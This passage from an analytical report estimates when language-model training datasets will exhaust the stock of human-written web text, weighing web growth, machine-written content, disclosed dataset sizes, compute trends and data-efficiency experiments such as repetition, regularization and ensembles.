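Villalobos and colleagues also based the upper end of their range on a gross rate. They reasoned that to keep the index the same size, people must create enough pages to replace those lost to broken links, which suggested growth of around 10 percent. They rejected higher rates because these would require the average user to create more and more pages, whereas measures such as tweets per Twitter user had stayed roughly constant.

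Net growth is the right measure for a developer who collects text from today's web, but gross growth matters more to one who uses archives, because a saved copy remains after the original page is gone. Suppose the web always holds 300 trillion tokens of usable text, 27 percent of it is replaced every year, and archives save everything. The archives would then gain 81 trillion tokens a year, which would delay exhaustion by a little under a year. The real delay would be shorter, since no archive is complete and new web addresses often hold old text.

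Turnover also makes it hard to infer growth from the size of an archive. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano of the Common Crawl Foundation calculated how many new addresses repeated crawls would find on a web of constant size. With the German values for c and α, more than a quarter of the addresses in each half-yearly crawl would be new, however long the crawling went on. A third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl were at new addresses, which is therefore compatible with a web that isn't growing. The total number of pages in a crawl is no better a guide to growth, because it depends on the operator's settings, such as the page limit for each site.

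The same problem affects measurements of the text itself. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset built from the German university crawls, records when each text first appeared in the archive. In this dataset, the share of web-page tokens that were new to the archive fell from 92 percent in the February 2013 crawl to 41 percent in June 2025, and the share for PDF documents fell from 49 to 8 percent. The share can fall even if people write as much as before, because a fuller archive already contains more of what each crawl finds. The 2025 crawl still added 4.7 billion new tokens.

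### Seven national webs crawled twice

*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) has the measurement closest to 20 percent. It compares text collected from the Bosnian, Bulgarian, Croatian, Macedonian, Montenegrin, Serbian and Slovenian webs in 2024 with a collection from 2021 and 2022. The methods were nearly identical, and the newer collection had 57 percent more words. That is growth of 25 percent a year if the crawls were two years apart, or 16 percent if three.

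Growth varied between countries. The Croatian and Slovenian collections grew by about 30 percent, or 9 to 14 percent a year, while the Bulgarian and Montenegrin ones nearly doubled.

The comparison also shows that gross growth can be much larger than net growth. For every 100 texts in the older collection, the newer one had 146, because it lacked about 73 of the old texts and added about 119 new ones. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues concluded that most of the older content had disappeared from the web, but a crawl that reaches only part of the web also misses pages that still exist. With the German values, a second crawl two and a half years later would find only 21 percent of the old addresses, even though 46 percent would still exist.

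Incomplete coverage could also have distorted the measured growth rate. The team attributed the increase to growth of the web because they had hardly changed their methods, but the same methods may have reached a larger share of the web the second time. Even if the rate is right for these countries, their 17 billion words are too small a part of the world's text to show that the whole web grows equally fast.

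### Machine-written text

The stock as defined here excludes AI output, so its growth rate, g, should too, but AI output is increasingly hard to exclude. In several of the South Slavic collections, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues inspected the 250 sites with the most text and removed those with mainly machine-written or otherwise poor content. The removed sites accounted for 1 percent of texts in the older crawl and 15 percent in the newer one. The published growth of 57 percent excludes these sites but may include machine-written text from smaller ones.

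AI models produce enough text to change the growth rate g substantially. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 46 trillion tokens a year, or 9 to 25 percent of what Villalobos and colleagues estimated people uploaded that year. If all of it had appeared on the indexed web, it would have added 9 percentage points to g. But the figure covers everything the models wrote, including answers in private chats, so it doesn't show how much of it people published.

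Studies of web pages measure the published part more directly. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. It flagged 10 percent of the pages from July 2026, and 35 percent of those published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The second figure is less reliable because, as Pew explains in its methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and they aren't a random selection. With 10,000 pages per crawl, that means at most about 1,500 dated pages in each. A separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, using the Internet Archive, also found 35 percent for newly published websites.

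Pew's two percentages give a rough estimate of g. The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages before ChatGPT existed, so it probably flags about 1 percent of older pages by mistake. If it flags 35 percent of newer pages and 10 percent of all pages, newer pages must make up about 26 percent of all pages. Adding that many in a little over three and a half years means growth of about 9 percent a year. Leaving out the flagged pages lowers the rate to about 6 percent, which brings exhaustion forward by less than two months in the standard example.

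Net growth would be lower than both figures because the calculation can't count older pages that have disappeared since 2022. The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that pages with and without dates contain similar shares of AI text. Total growth would reach 20 percent a year only if the detector flagged about 20 percent of newer pages instead of 35 percent.

Visokay and colleagues found much more AI text than Pew did. They used two detectors and corrected for the mistakes of both, including missed AI text. They estimated that 24 percent of all usable pages in August 2026, and 33 percent of pages entirely in English, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Correcting Pew's 10 percent for missed text would raise it to only about 13 percent, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as the threshold for flagging a page or the choice of pages. The estimate for other languages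 is less certain, because the only detector used on them caught just 36 percent of AI text in tests.

The share of pages with AI text has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, so it rose from about 16 to 24 percent in one year, while the share without AI text fell from 84 to 76 percent. The total number of pages must have grown by almost 11 percent that year to keep the number without AI text the same. If the total grew by only 5 percent, the number without AI text shrank by 5 percent.

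That calculation probably understates the growth of human writing, since Visokay and colleagues included pages that people wrote and AI edited in their count of AI text. It also applies only to the live web. Developers who keep archived copies don't lose human text when pages disappear, so for them g can't fall below zero. For a developer who relies on the live web alone, a stock that shrinks by 5 percent a year brings exhaustion forward by two and a half months.

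## How fast training datasets are growing now

Published estimates of how fast training datasets grow range from 1.7-fold to 3.7-fold a year. Dataset sizes that developers have disclosed since April 2024 suggest a slower rate, perhaps 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, 10 percent annual growth in the stock of text would delay exhaustion by two years instead of a few months. But the evidence for the slower rate is thin, and one recent model may be a counterexample.

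### Why the published estimates differ

| Estimate | Growth per year | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 projection | 1.7-fold | 1990 to 2022 | 79 language models |
| 2024 projection | 2.4-fold | 2010 to 2024 | about 80 large language models |
| Epoch AI's data trends page | 3.7-fold | 2010 to August 2025 | about 200 language models, many of them small |

The 2022 rate is the lowest partly because its data go back to 1990, and datasets seem to have grown more slowly before about 2014. For the 2024 rate, Villalobos and colleagues included only large language models from 2010 onward. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the dataset sizes.

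Epoch AI doesn't explain on its trends page how it calculated the 3.7-fold rate, but the page includes a table of models. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the language dataset sizes in that table also gives about 3.7-fold a year, so the published rate probably comes from a similar fit. About 20 of the models, all from 2015 to 2020, used standard test collections of only one or two million words. Leaving them out lowers the rate to about 3.2-fold a year.

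The exhaustion date depends on the largest training datasets, but a trend fitted to all models measures the growth of a typical one. In Epoch AI's table, the typical dataset (the geometric mean) grew nearly a millionfold, from about 9 million words or tokens in 2017 to about 8 trillion in 2024. The largest grew about 140-fold, from 130 billion to 18 trillion. Most of the typical dataset's growth was therefore catching up with the largest, which can't continue once most notable models use almost as much text as the largest ones.

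Epoch AI found a similar pattern in training computation. The computation used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. Among the ten largest language models at any given time, growth slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, once language models had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

### The outlying figure for gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model released in August 2025, has by far the largest dataset in the table, at 150 trillion tokens. OpenAI has not published the dataset's size, and Epoch AI appears to have calculated it from an estimate of the training computation.

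The model uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters on each token. With this number as N in C ≈ 6ND, the listed computation of 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations gives 160 trillion tokens. The same calculation for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model with 3.6 billion active parameters, gives 25 trillion, close to the 23 trillion in the table. This calculation would also explain why two models released on the same day have listed datasets that differ more than sixfold.

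This method assumes that all the computation went into training on text. But OpenAI also spent computation on reasoning training, which needs little human text. If OpenAI had used 36 trillion tokens of text for gpt-oss-120b, training on them once would account for less than a quarter of the estimated computation. The 150 trillion figure is therefore poor evidence of how much text OpenAI had. It has almost no effect on the 3.7-fold rate, which is based on about 200 models.

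### What developers have disclosed since 2024

Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes an increase from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024. Qwen3 followed in April 2025 with about 36 trillion tokens across three training stages, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). That is about 2.4 times as many as Llama 3 had a year earlier, which matches the growth that the 2024 projection assumed.

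Disclosed datasets did not keep growing at that pace over the following year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, describes a dataset of more than 32 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the 14.8 trillion of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, but less than Qwen3's total. DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two models, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion. It released both on 24 April 2026 (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026).

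Two larger figures appeared in the summer of 2026, both for models that take images as well as text. One is for Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. The lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives a release date of 15 July and lists text, images, audio and video among the training data.

The other figure comes from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which wrote in its June announcement of M3 that it could now scale training data to "the order of 100 trillion tokens". It is unclear from this wording whether M3 itself used that much, but Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, takes it to mean that M3 did. The total includes images as well as text, and MiniMax attributes the increase to a rebuilt system for preparing data that mixes the two.

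### The exhaustion date at slower growth

From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, disclosed datasets grew from 15 trillion to 32 trillion tokens in two years. The average growth factor is the square root of 32/15, or 1.46 a year. With an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, the gap in April 2026 was 9.4, so the wait with a constant stock is:

T = log 9.4 / log 1.46 = 5.9 years

If the stock of web text grows by 10 percent a year, training datasets will exhaust it in 7.9 years. The stock's growth then offsets 25 percent of each year's dataset growth, compared with 11 percent when datasets grow 2.4-fold a year.

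The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of models. Each row starts from the size of the later dataset in the pair, and the row for the 2024 projection starts from the size of DeepSeek-V4's dataset.

| Basis for dataset growth | Growth per year | Starting size (trillion tokens) | Wait with a constant stock (years) | Wait with 10% stock growth (years) | Added by stock growth (years) |
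|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 to Inkling | 1.2-fold | 45 | 10.3 | 21.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4 | 1.46-fold | 32 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 to Inkling | 1.6-fold | 45 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 2024 projection | 2.4-fold | 32 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 to MiniMax M3 | 2.4-fold | 100 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

If M3 really used 100 trillion tokens and all of them were text, datasets are still growing as fast as the 2024 projection assumed, and the stock of text runs out in late 2027. If only a third of its data is text, M3 falls on the same slow trend as DeepSeek-V4. How M3 is counted therefore determines whether growth in the stock delays exhaustion by two months or two years.

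When training datasets grow 1.46-fold a year, small errors in the stock's growth rate shift the exhaustion date more than in the standard example. The first percentage point of annual stock growth delays exhaustion by about two months, compared with 16 days in that example. Growth of 6 percent a year, the rough estimate from Pew's data after removing AI-written pages, would delay it by about 13 months.

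The estimate of 300 trillion tokens also dates from 2024. If the stock has grown by 10 percent a year since then, it had reached about 370 trillion tokens by April 2026, which delays exhaustion by another nine months.

The size of the stock is still a larger source of uncertainty than its growth rate. With a constant stock and datasets growing 1.46-fold a year, 100 trillion tokens would last 3.0 years and 1,000 trillion would last 9.1. That six-year difference is about three times the effect of raising stock growth from 0 to 10 percent, compared with more than five times in the standard example.

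### Why the disclosed sizes may mislead

The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the sizes of their datasets. The developers that do mostly train with less computation. By the 6ND rule, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and training Inkling took about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Both are less than a third of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI lists for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024. Slow growth in the published sizes is therefore weak evidence about the largest datasets.

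Some developers of downloadable models have also become less open about the size of their datasets. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a dataset of 15.5 trillion tokens for its model Kimi K2 (*Kimi K2*, 2025). For the model's successor, Kimi K2.5, it added about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). But for Kimi K3, a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters, NVIDIA lists the size of the text dataset as undisclosed.

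Many disclosed totals also include text written by AI, which the stock excludes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a dataset of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The largest model used 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training stage. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a 17-trillion-token dataset for which the company's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. In both cases, the human-written part is probably smaller than Llama 3's dataset.

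DeepSeek doesn't say how much of V4's training data is synthetic, though it removed mass-produced and templated pages from its web data. If the synthetic share were the same as in K2-Horizon's dataset, V4 would have only about 17 trillion tokens of human text, which is growth of 8 percent a year since Llama 3. At that rate, datasets would never catch up with a stock of text growing by 10 percent a year. This is only an illustration, but it shows how much the result depends on the synthetic share, which developers rarely publish.

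Totals can also include repeated text. Epoch AI's table lists a dataset of 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but its figure for the model's training computation implies that Meta trained Scout on 40 trillion. Meta probably used some of the data more than once. Comparing Scout's 40 trillion with another model's count of distinct tokens would overstate the growth of datasets.

The amount of text in a token also depends on the tokenizer. Motif 3, a model from August 2026, has a tokenizer that can combine several words into one token. *Motif 3* (2026) puts the model's training data at 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compares. If datasets grow 1.46-fold a year, a 20 percent error in the size of the largest dataset moves the exhaustion date by almost six months, about as much as a change of three percentage points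 in the growth rate of the stock of web text.

Growth rates differ widely between developers. Alibaba's datasets grew 12-fold in 17 months, from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen-72B to 36 trillion for Qwen3. DeepSeek's grew about 1.8-fold a year between V3 and V4. A trend fitted to a few such models depends heavily on which developer has the largest dataset at the start and end of the period.

### What growth in computation implies

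Dataset growth can also be estimated from training computation, even when developers don't disclose dataset sizes. If training computation grows fivefold a year, compute-optimal datasets grow 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for computation growth in the largest language models after mid-2020 is 3.1-fold to 7.3-fold a year, which corresponds to dataset growth of 1.8-fold to 2.7-fold. Even the low end is faster than the growth from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, which was 1.46-fold a year.

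Training computation also gives a rough idea of how large the undisclosed datasets could be. Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold to fivefold a year from that level, it would reach between 3.2 × 10²⁷ and 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. The compute-optimal datasets for runs of those sizes are about 100 trillion and 145 trillion tokens, three to four and a half times as large as DeepSeek-V4's.

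At those sizes, a constant stock of 300 trillion tokens would last another 11 to 18 months. If the stock grew 10 percent a year, it would last only six weeks to three months longer. These dates agree well with the 2024 forecast, but they assume that developers use all their computation to train on text and balance model size against the amount of data as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

The models with disclosed datasets don't follow that rule. A compute-optimal model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need only 5.7 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used. A developer in this position can use more computation for some time without needing more text. DeepSeek could use 34 times as much computation before a compute-optimal model needed a larger dataset.

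That figure is too high for a model as sparse as V4-Pro, which uses about one in 33 of its parameters on each token. Nesov used a ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter for such models, which makes the compute-optimal dataset about 20 trillion tokens. DeepSeek could then use only 2.8 times as much computation before it needed more text, a point it would reach in about eight months if computation grows fivefold a year.

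### Why dataset growth may have slowed

Developers may have moved computation from training on text datasets to other kinds of training. If total training computation grows fivefold a year while compute-optimal datasets grow only 1.46-fold, the computation used on text grows 2.1-fold a year. Its share of the total would fall from 100 percent to 18 percent in two years. The gpt-oss figures are compatible with a change that fast, but no developer has published enough detail to confirm it.

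Moonshot AI's plans offer some support for this. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the model, describes a roadmap in which pre-training has to catch up before the company pushes both forms of scaling further. If other developers reach the same view, dataset growth could speed up again, and web growth would again do little to delay exhaustion.

K2-Horizon's training fits this explanation less well. Its developers trained the largest model on about 17 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on examples containing another 330 billion, 2 percent as many. They also spent 4.7 days training separate versions with rewards in five subject areas. The report doesn't give the total computation for that stage, so its share could be larger than the short duration suggests.

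Better filtering is another possible cause. DeepSeek wrote that it kept refining how it built its dataset, with particular attention to long documents such as scientific papers. Kimi (2026) attributes K3's improved efficiency partly to refined training methods and data. The commentary puts the overall gain at about 2.5-fold over K2, but some of that comes from changes to the model's design.

Stricter filtering does not necessarily delay exhaustion, because it can shrink the stock of usable text as well as the datasets. If a developer keeps half as much of each web page collection and the usable stock also halves, the dataset is still the same share of the stock. Filtering delays exhaustion only if developers need less text for the same result and therefore leave out usable text.

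Scarcity may also be slowing growth already. Moonshot AI cited the increasingly limited supply of high-quality human data in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. Developers can face scarcity even though the effective stock is about nine times the size of DeepSeek-V4's dataset, because that stock covers the whole indexed web and includes the benefit of repeating data. A developer who relies on Common Crawl and keeps 10 to 40 percent of its 130 trillion tokens has only 13 trillion to 52 trillion distinct tokens.

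The largest disclosed datasets, except M3's, are all within that range. Their developers also used code, books and other sources, so the datasets' size doesn't prove that they have run out of web pages. The large shares of synthetic text in K2-Horizon's and Trinity Large's datasets may be a sign that good human text is hard to find, but developers also generate synthetic text to teach particular skills, such as mathematical reasoning.

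If scarcity is the cause, the wait of 5.9 years is misleading. The formula treats dataset growth as independent of the stock, but datasets would be growing more slowly because developers were already running short of usable text. The two curves would then meet later, or never, while the shortage held back training. Growth in the stock would also have a more direct effect than the formula allows, because developers who had used all the good text they could find would depend on new writing for more human text. Their datasets could then grow only as fast as the supply.

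## Experiments on using the same text better

In the standard example, growth of 5 percent a year in the stock of text delays exhaustion by less than three months. Recent experiments suggest that developers could delay it much longer by getting more out of the text they already have. But the largest gains come from experiments on small models and require far more computation than ordinary training.

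### What repeated passes are worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, ran the experiments behind Epoch AI's allowance for repetition. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. In one set of runs they kept the computation constant and varied the amount of distinct text, so models with less text made more passes over it. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one of the same size that made a single pass over 178 billion.

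Further passes helped less and less. The team described the decline with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

effective dataset = D × (1 + H × (1 − e^(−n/H)))

Here D is the number of distinct tokens, n is the number of passes after the first, and H is a constant the team estimated at about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth as much as one epoch on 3.7D distinct tokens, 16 epochs are worth as much as one on 10.5D, and no number of epochs is worth more than one on 16D.

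Villalobos and colleagues estimated from this work that the maximum gain is 3 to 15 times. They lowered the top of the range to 5 because a 15-fold gain would require a very inefficient training run, and developers typically trained for only one to four epochs. By the formula, a fivefold gain takes between five and six epochs. Raising the upper limit from 5 back to 15 would delay exhaustion by another 1.3 years.

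The 2023 formula can't describe overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of repeats and to the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. The modified law fitted the 2023 team's own data better than the 2023 formula did.

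Lovelace's team also tested the model size and number of epochs that each formula gives as best. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs. The new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model made better predictions.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* measures the value of repeated text more directly, by comparing each run on repeated text with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. At up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four to five epochs. Five epochs would then be worth about as much as one pass over three times as much fresh text, whereas the 2023 formula gives 4.5 times. That difference moves the exhaustion date by six months, twice as much as 5 percent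 growth in the stock does.

At 300 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens kept half their value for about ten epochs. Overtraining uses up text sooner but also makes repetition more useful.

These gains may not carry over to very large models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that larger ones gained less from repetition. Their fitted formula implies that a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion distinct tokens could gain the equivalent of at most about 20 percent more text by repeating them. If Epoch AI's allowance for repetition fell from threefold to 1.2-fold, exhaustion would come about a year earlier.

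This is an extrapolation over more than a thousandfold increase in model size, and other evidence points against it. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, model size hardly mattered when the number of tokens per parameter stayed the same. The 2023 result for 8.7 billion parameters also suggests a slower decline, although a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in effective data.

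### Fixed text and unlimited computation

Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline followed existing practice: they repeated the text, enlarged the model and chose the best number of epochs for each size. Both repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually made the results worse. For example, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million.

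Stronger regularization solved this problem. Regularization is any technique that discourages a model from memorizing its training data. The team used weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Developers usually set its strength to about 0.1, but the best value for the team's two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual strength. When the team tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs together, the loss fell steadily as models grew:

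L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The formula, where N is in billions of parameters, predicts a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The baseline's best loss was 3.75.

The team then trained ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same text whose predictions are averaged. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The team estimated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17. The baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

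This fivefold gain depends on extrapolating both the number of models and their size to infinity. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a 3.75-fold gain. The team repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated gains of about fivefold throughout. Its fitted curves predict that the gain would persist with more text, but DeepSeek-V4's dataset is 20,000 times the size of the largest one in these experiments.

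An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, because every member has to process every request. Kim's team reduced this computation through distillation, training a smaller model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model.

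### Replications and later methods

The benefit of strong weight decay has the best support. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Tuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

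Xu and colleagues also had their models predict text from both the originals and copies with randomly hidden words. They estimated that this was worth another 1.3 times as much text.

Other groups have also had good results with ensembles. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, trained on 100 million tokens, that performed as well as a standard model normally would with a billion. In *q0* (2026), Mandal, Berman and colleagues raised this tenfold gain to 12.9-fold. They saved 480 versions of the model during five long training runs instead of training every ensemble member from scratch, and had most versions learn partly from the one before. The runs made 960 passes over the text in total. The resulting ensemble would take too much computing power to use for many purposes, and the team did not try to distil it into a single model.

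Another method is to have a language model rewrite the training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) generated 32 rewritten versions of each document and trained on them along with the originals. This had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much original text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations between them had the same effect as having 1.80 times as much. Both methods gave further gains when the team combined them with ensembles.

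However, the rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had already learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment. Some of the gain may have come from that extra text, although the team expects rewriting to work without it. A developer who has already used all public text couldn't get the same benefit from a model trained on more text. Qin and colleagues also found that paraphrasing helps large models less, and their fitted formula predicts that it is ineffective at 7 billion parameters or more.

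### The gains in years

The formula for one-off increases in the stock also applies to a one-off gain in data efficiency, since a model that learns five times as much from each token needs a fifth as many tokens. The table assumes that datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year and the stock grows by 5 percent a year.

| Method | Gain | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked text, Xu and colleagues | 1.3-fold | 0.3 |
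| Rewritten text, Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 1.48- to 1.80-fold | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Strong weight decay, extrapolated, Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 2.29-fold | 1.0 |
| Ensemble of five models, Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 3.75-fold | 1.6 |
| Unlimited ensemble, extrapolated, Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 5.17-fold | 2.0 |
| Ensemble of saved versions, Mandal and colleagues | 12.9-fold | 3.1 |

A fivefold gain therefore delays exhaustion by about two years, roughly eight times the delay from 5 percent growth in the stock. The rows overlap, so adding their delays would overstate the total.

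The effective stock already includes the benefit of repeated epochs, so a gain counts in full only if the baseline model is also trained on repeated text, as it is in Kim's 2025 experiments. The 12.9-fold gain is relative to a standard model from the Slowrun project. If that model was trained on its text only once, part of the gain comes from repetition. Dividing by three to allow for this leaves a 4.3-fold gain, which would delay exhaustion by 1.8 years instead of 3.1.

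Computation is a larger obstacle. By the 6ND rule, training Kim's ensemble of five models took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming each model made 16 passes over the text, as the team's usual settings for ensembles imply. If repetition counts as tripling the text, a compute-optimal run on the same 200 million tokens would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1,200 times fewer.

In the standard example, the computation used for compute-optimal training grows about 5.8-fold each year. At that pace, a developer would need four years to increase computation 1,200-fold. Developers who reach the exhaustion date with just enough computation for a compute-optimal run would not have enough for the full gain until long afterwards. Measures that need less computation, such as stronger weight decay, could help earlier.

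### Data efficiency as a growth rate

If data efficiency improves every year, it has the same effect on the exhaustion date as faster growth in the stock. Let e be the yearly percentage improvement. The effective stock then grows by a factor of (1 + g) × (1 + e), and the wait becomes:

T = log R / (log G − log(1 + g) − log(1 + e))

If g is 5 percent, improving data efficiency by 10 percent a year delays exhaustion by about six months, and improving it by 20 percent a year delays exhaustion by 14 months. An improvement of 30 percent a year adds about as much time as a one-off fivefold gain. If data efficiency improved 2.3-fold a year, datasets would never catch up with the effective stock.

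Nobody has a good measurement of e. Most studies of efficiency measure how much less computation developers need for the same performance. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that this efficiency improves by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (95 percent interval 0.1 to 0.8), or 2.5-fold. They did not know how much of the improvement came from using less data.

One way to convert such estimates into savings of text is to assume that models stay compute-optimal and keep the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The text needed is then proportional to the square root of the computation. A 2.5-fold reduction in computation each year would cut the text needed 1.6-fold a year, delaying exhaustion by about five years. At the top of the interval, the text needed would fall 2.5-fold a year, and the supply would never run out.

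Other estimates of progress are much lower. An earlier study had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested innovations from that period and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. They concluded that some innovations help much more when developers use more computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale at about 2.6-fold over the same period, or 9 percent a year.

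Dwarkesh's *pretraining progress is mostly data* separates improvements in models from improvements in datasets. In small training runs, changes to models made training 3.7 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better data made it 12 times more efficient. It is hard to tell how much the gain from better data delays exhaustion, because developers often improve a dataset by discarding text, which shrinks the usable stock.

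| Source of the estimate | Computation saved per year | Implied data efficiency gain per year | Added delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on scale, 2012 to 2023 | 1.09-fold | 5% | 0.2 |
| Changes to models only, 2019 to 2025 | 1.24-fold | 12% | 0.6 |
| Changes to models and data, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | 37% | 2.6 |
| Estimate cited by Villalobos and colleagues | 2.5-fold | 58% | 5.2 |

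The implied delays range from about three months to more than five years. Even this range depends on the square-root conversion, which would be wrong if developers had mostly found ways to use smaller models or operations that need less compute. The recent experiments on small datasets don't give a yearly rate. Q Labs achieved its tenfold gain within a few weeks, but partly by applying known methods that developers had little reason to use while text was plentiful.

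### Growth after the exhaustion date

Once a training run uses the whole effective stock, datasets can grow only as fast as the stock does, unless developers find other data or get more out of each token. The stock's growth then matters much more. In compute-optimal training, computation rises with the square of dataset size, so a stock that grows 5 percent a year supports about 10 percent more computation each year.

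| Growth of datasets | Yearly growth in compute-optimal computation | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year, before exhaustion | 5.8-fold | 1.3 years |
| 20% a year | 44% | 6 years |
| 10% a year | 21% | 12 years |
| 5% a year | 10% | 24 years |
| 0% a year | none | never |

Raising the growth of the text stock from 5 to 10 percent delays exhaustion by only about three months in the standard example. After exhaustion, the faster growth halves the time that compute-optimal training needs for each tenfold increase in computation.

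Developers could also keep enlarging their models without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to bring gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before a plateau. With the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, reaching that limit would take two to three orders of magnitude more computation.

The scaling law roughly explains this limit. In a compute-optimal model, model size and dataset size each account for about half of the loss that further scaling could remove, so enlarging the model without limit would remove only the half due to model size. In ordinary scaling, the removable loss falls with computation to the power 0.15, so halving it takes about 100 times as much computation. If the stock of text grows 5 percent a year, waiting for enough text to achieve the same reduction would take 47 years.

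The estimate may be too high for models that repeat their text, because Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of distinct text hurts larger models more, whereas the Chinchilla law treats the effects of model size and dataset size as separate. The fivefold gain from Kim's 2025 experiments also depends partly on very large models, so it overlaps with this estimate and developers couldn't count both in full.

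After the plateau, progress would depend on new text and better data efficiency. If the stock of text grew 5 percent a year and data efficiency improved by 20 percent a year, the effective stock would grow 26 percent a year. The computation used for compute-optimal training could then grow 59 percent a year, or tenfold in five years.
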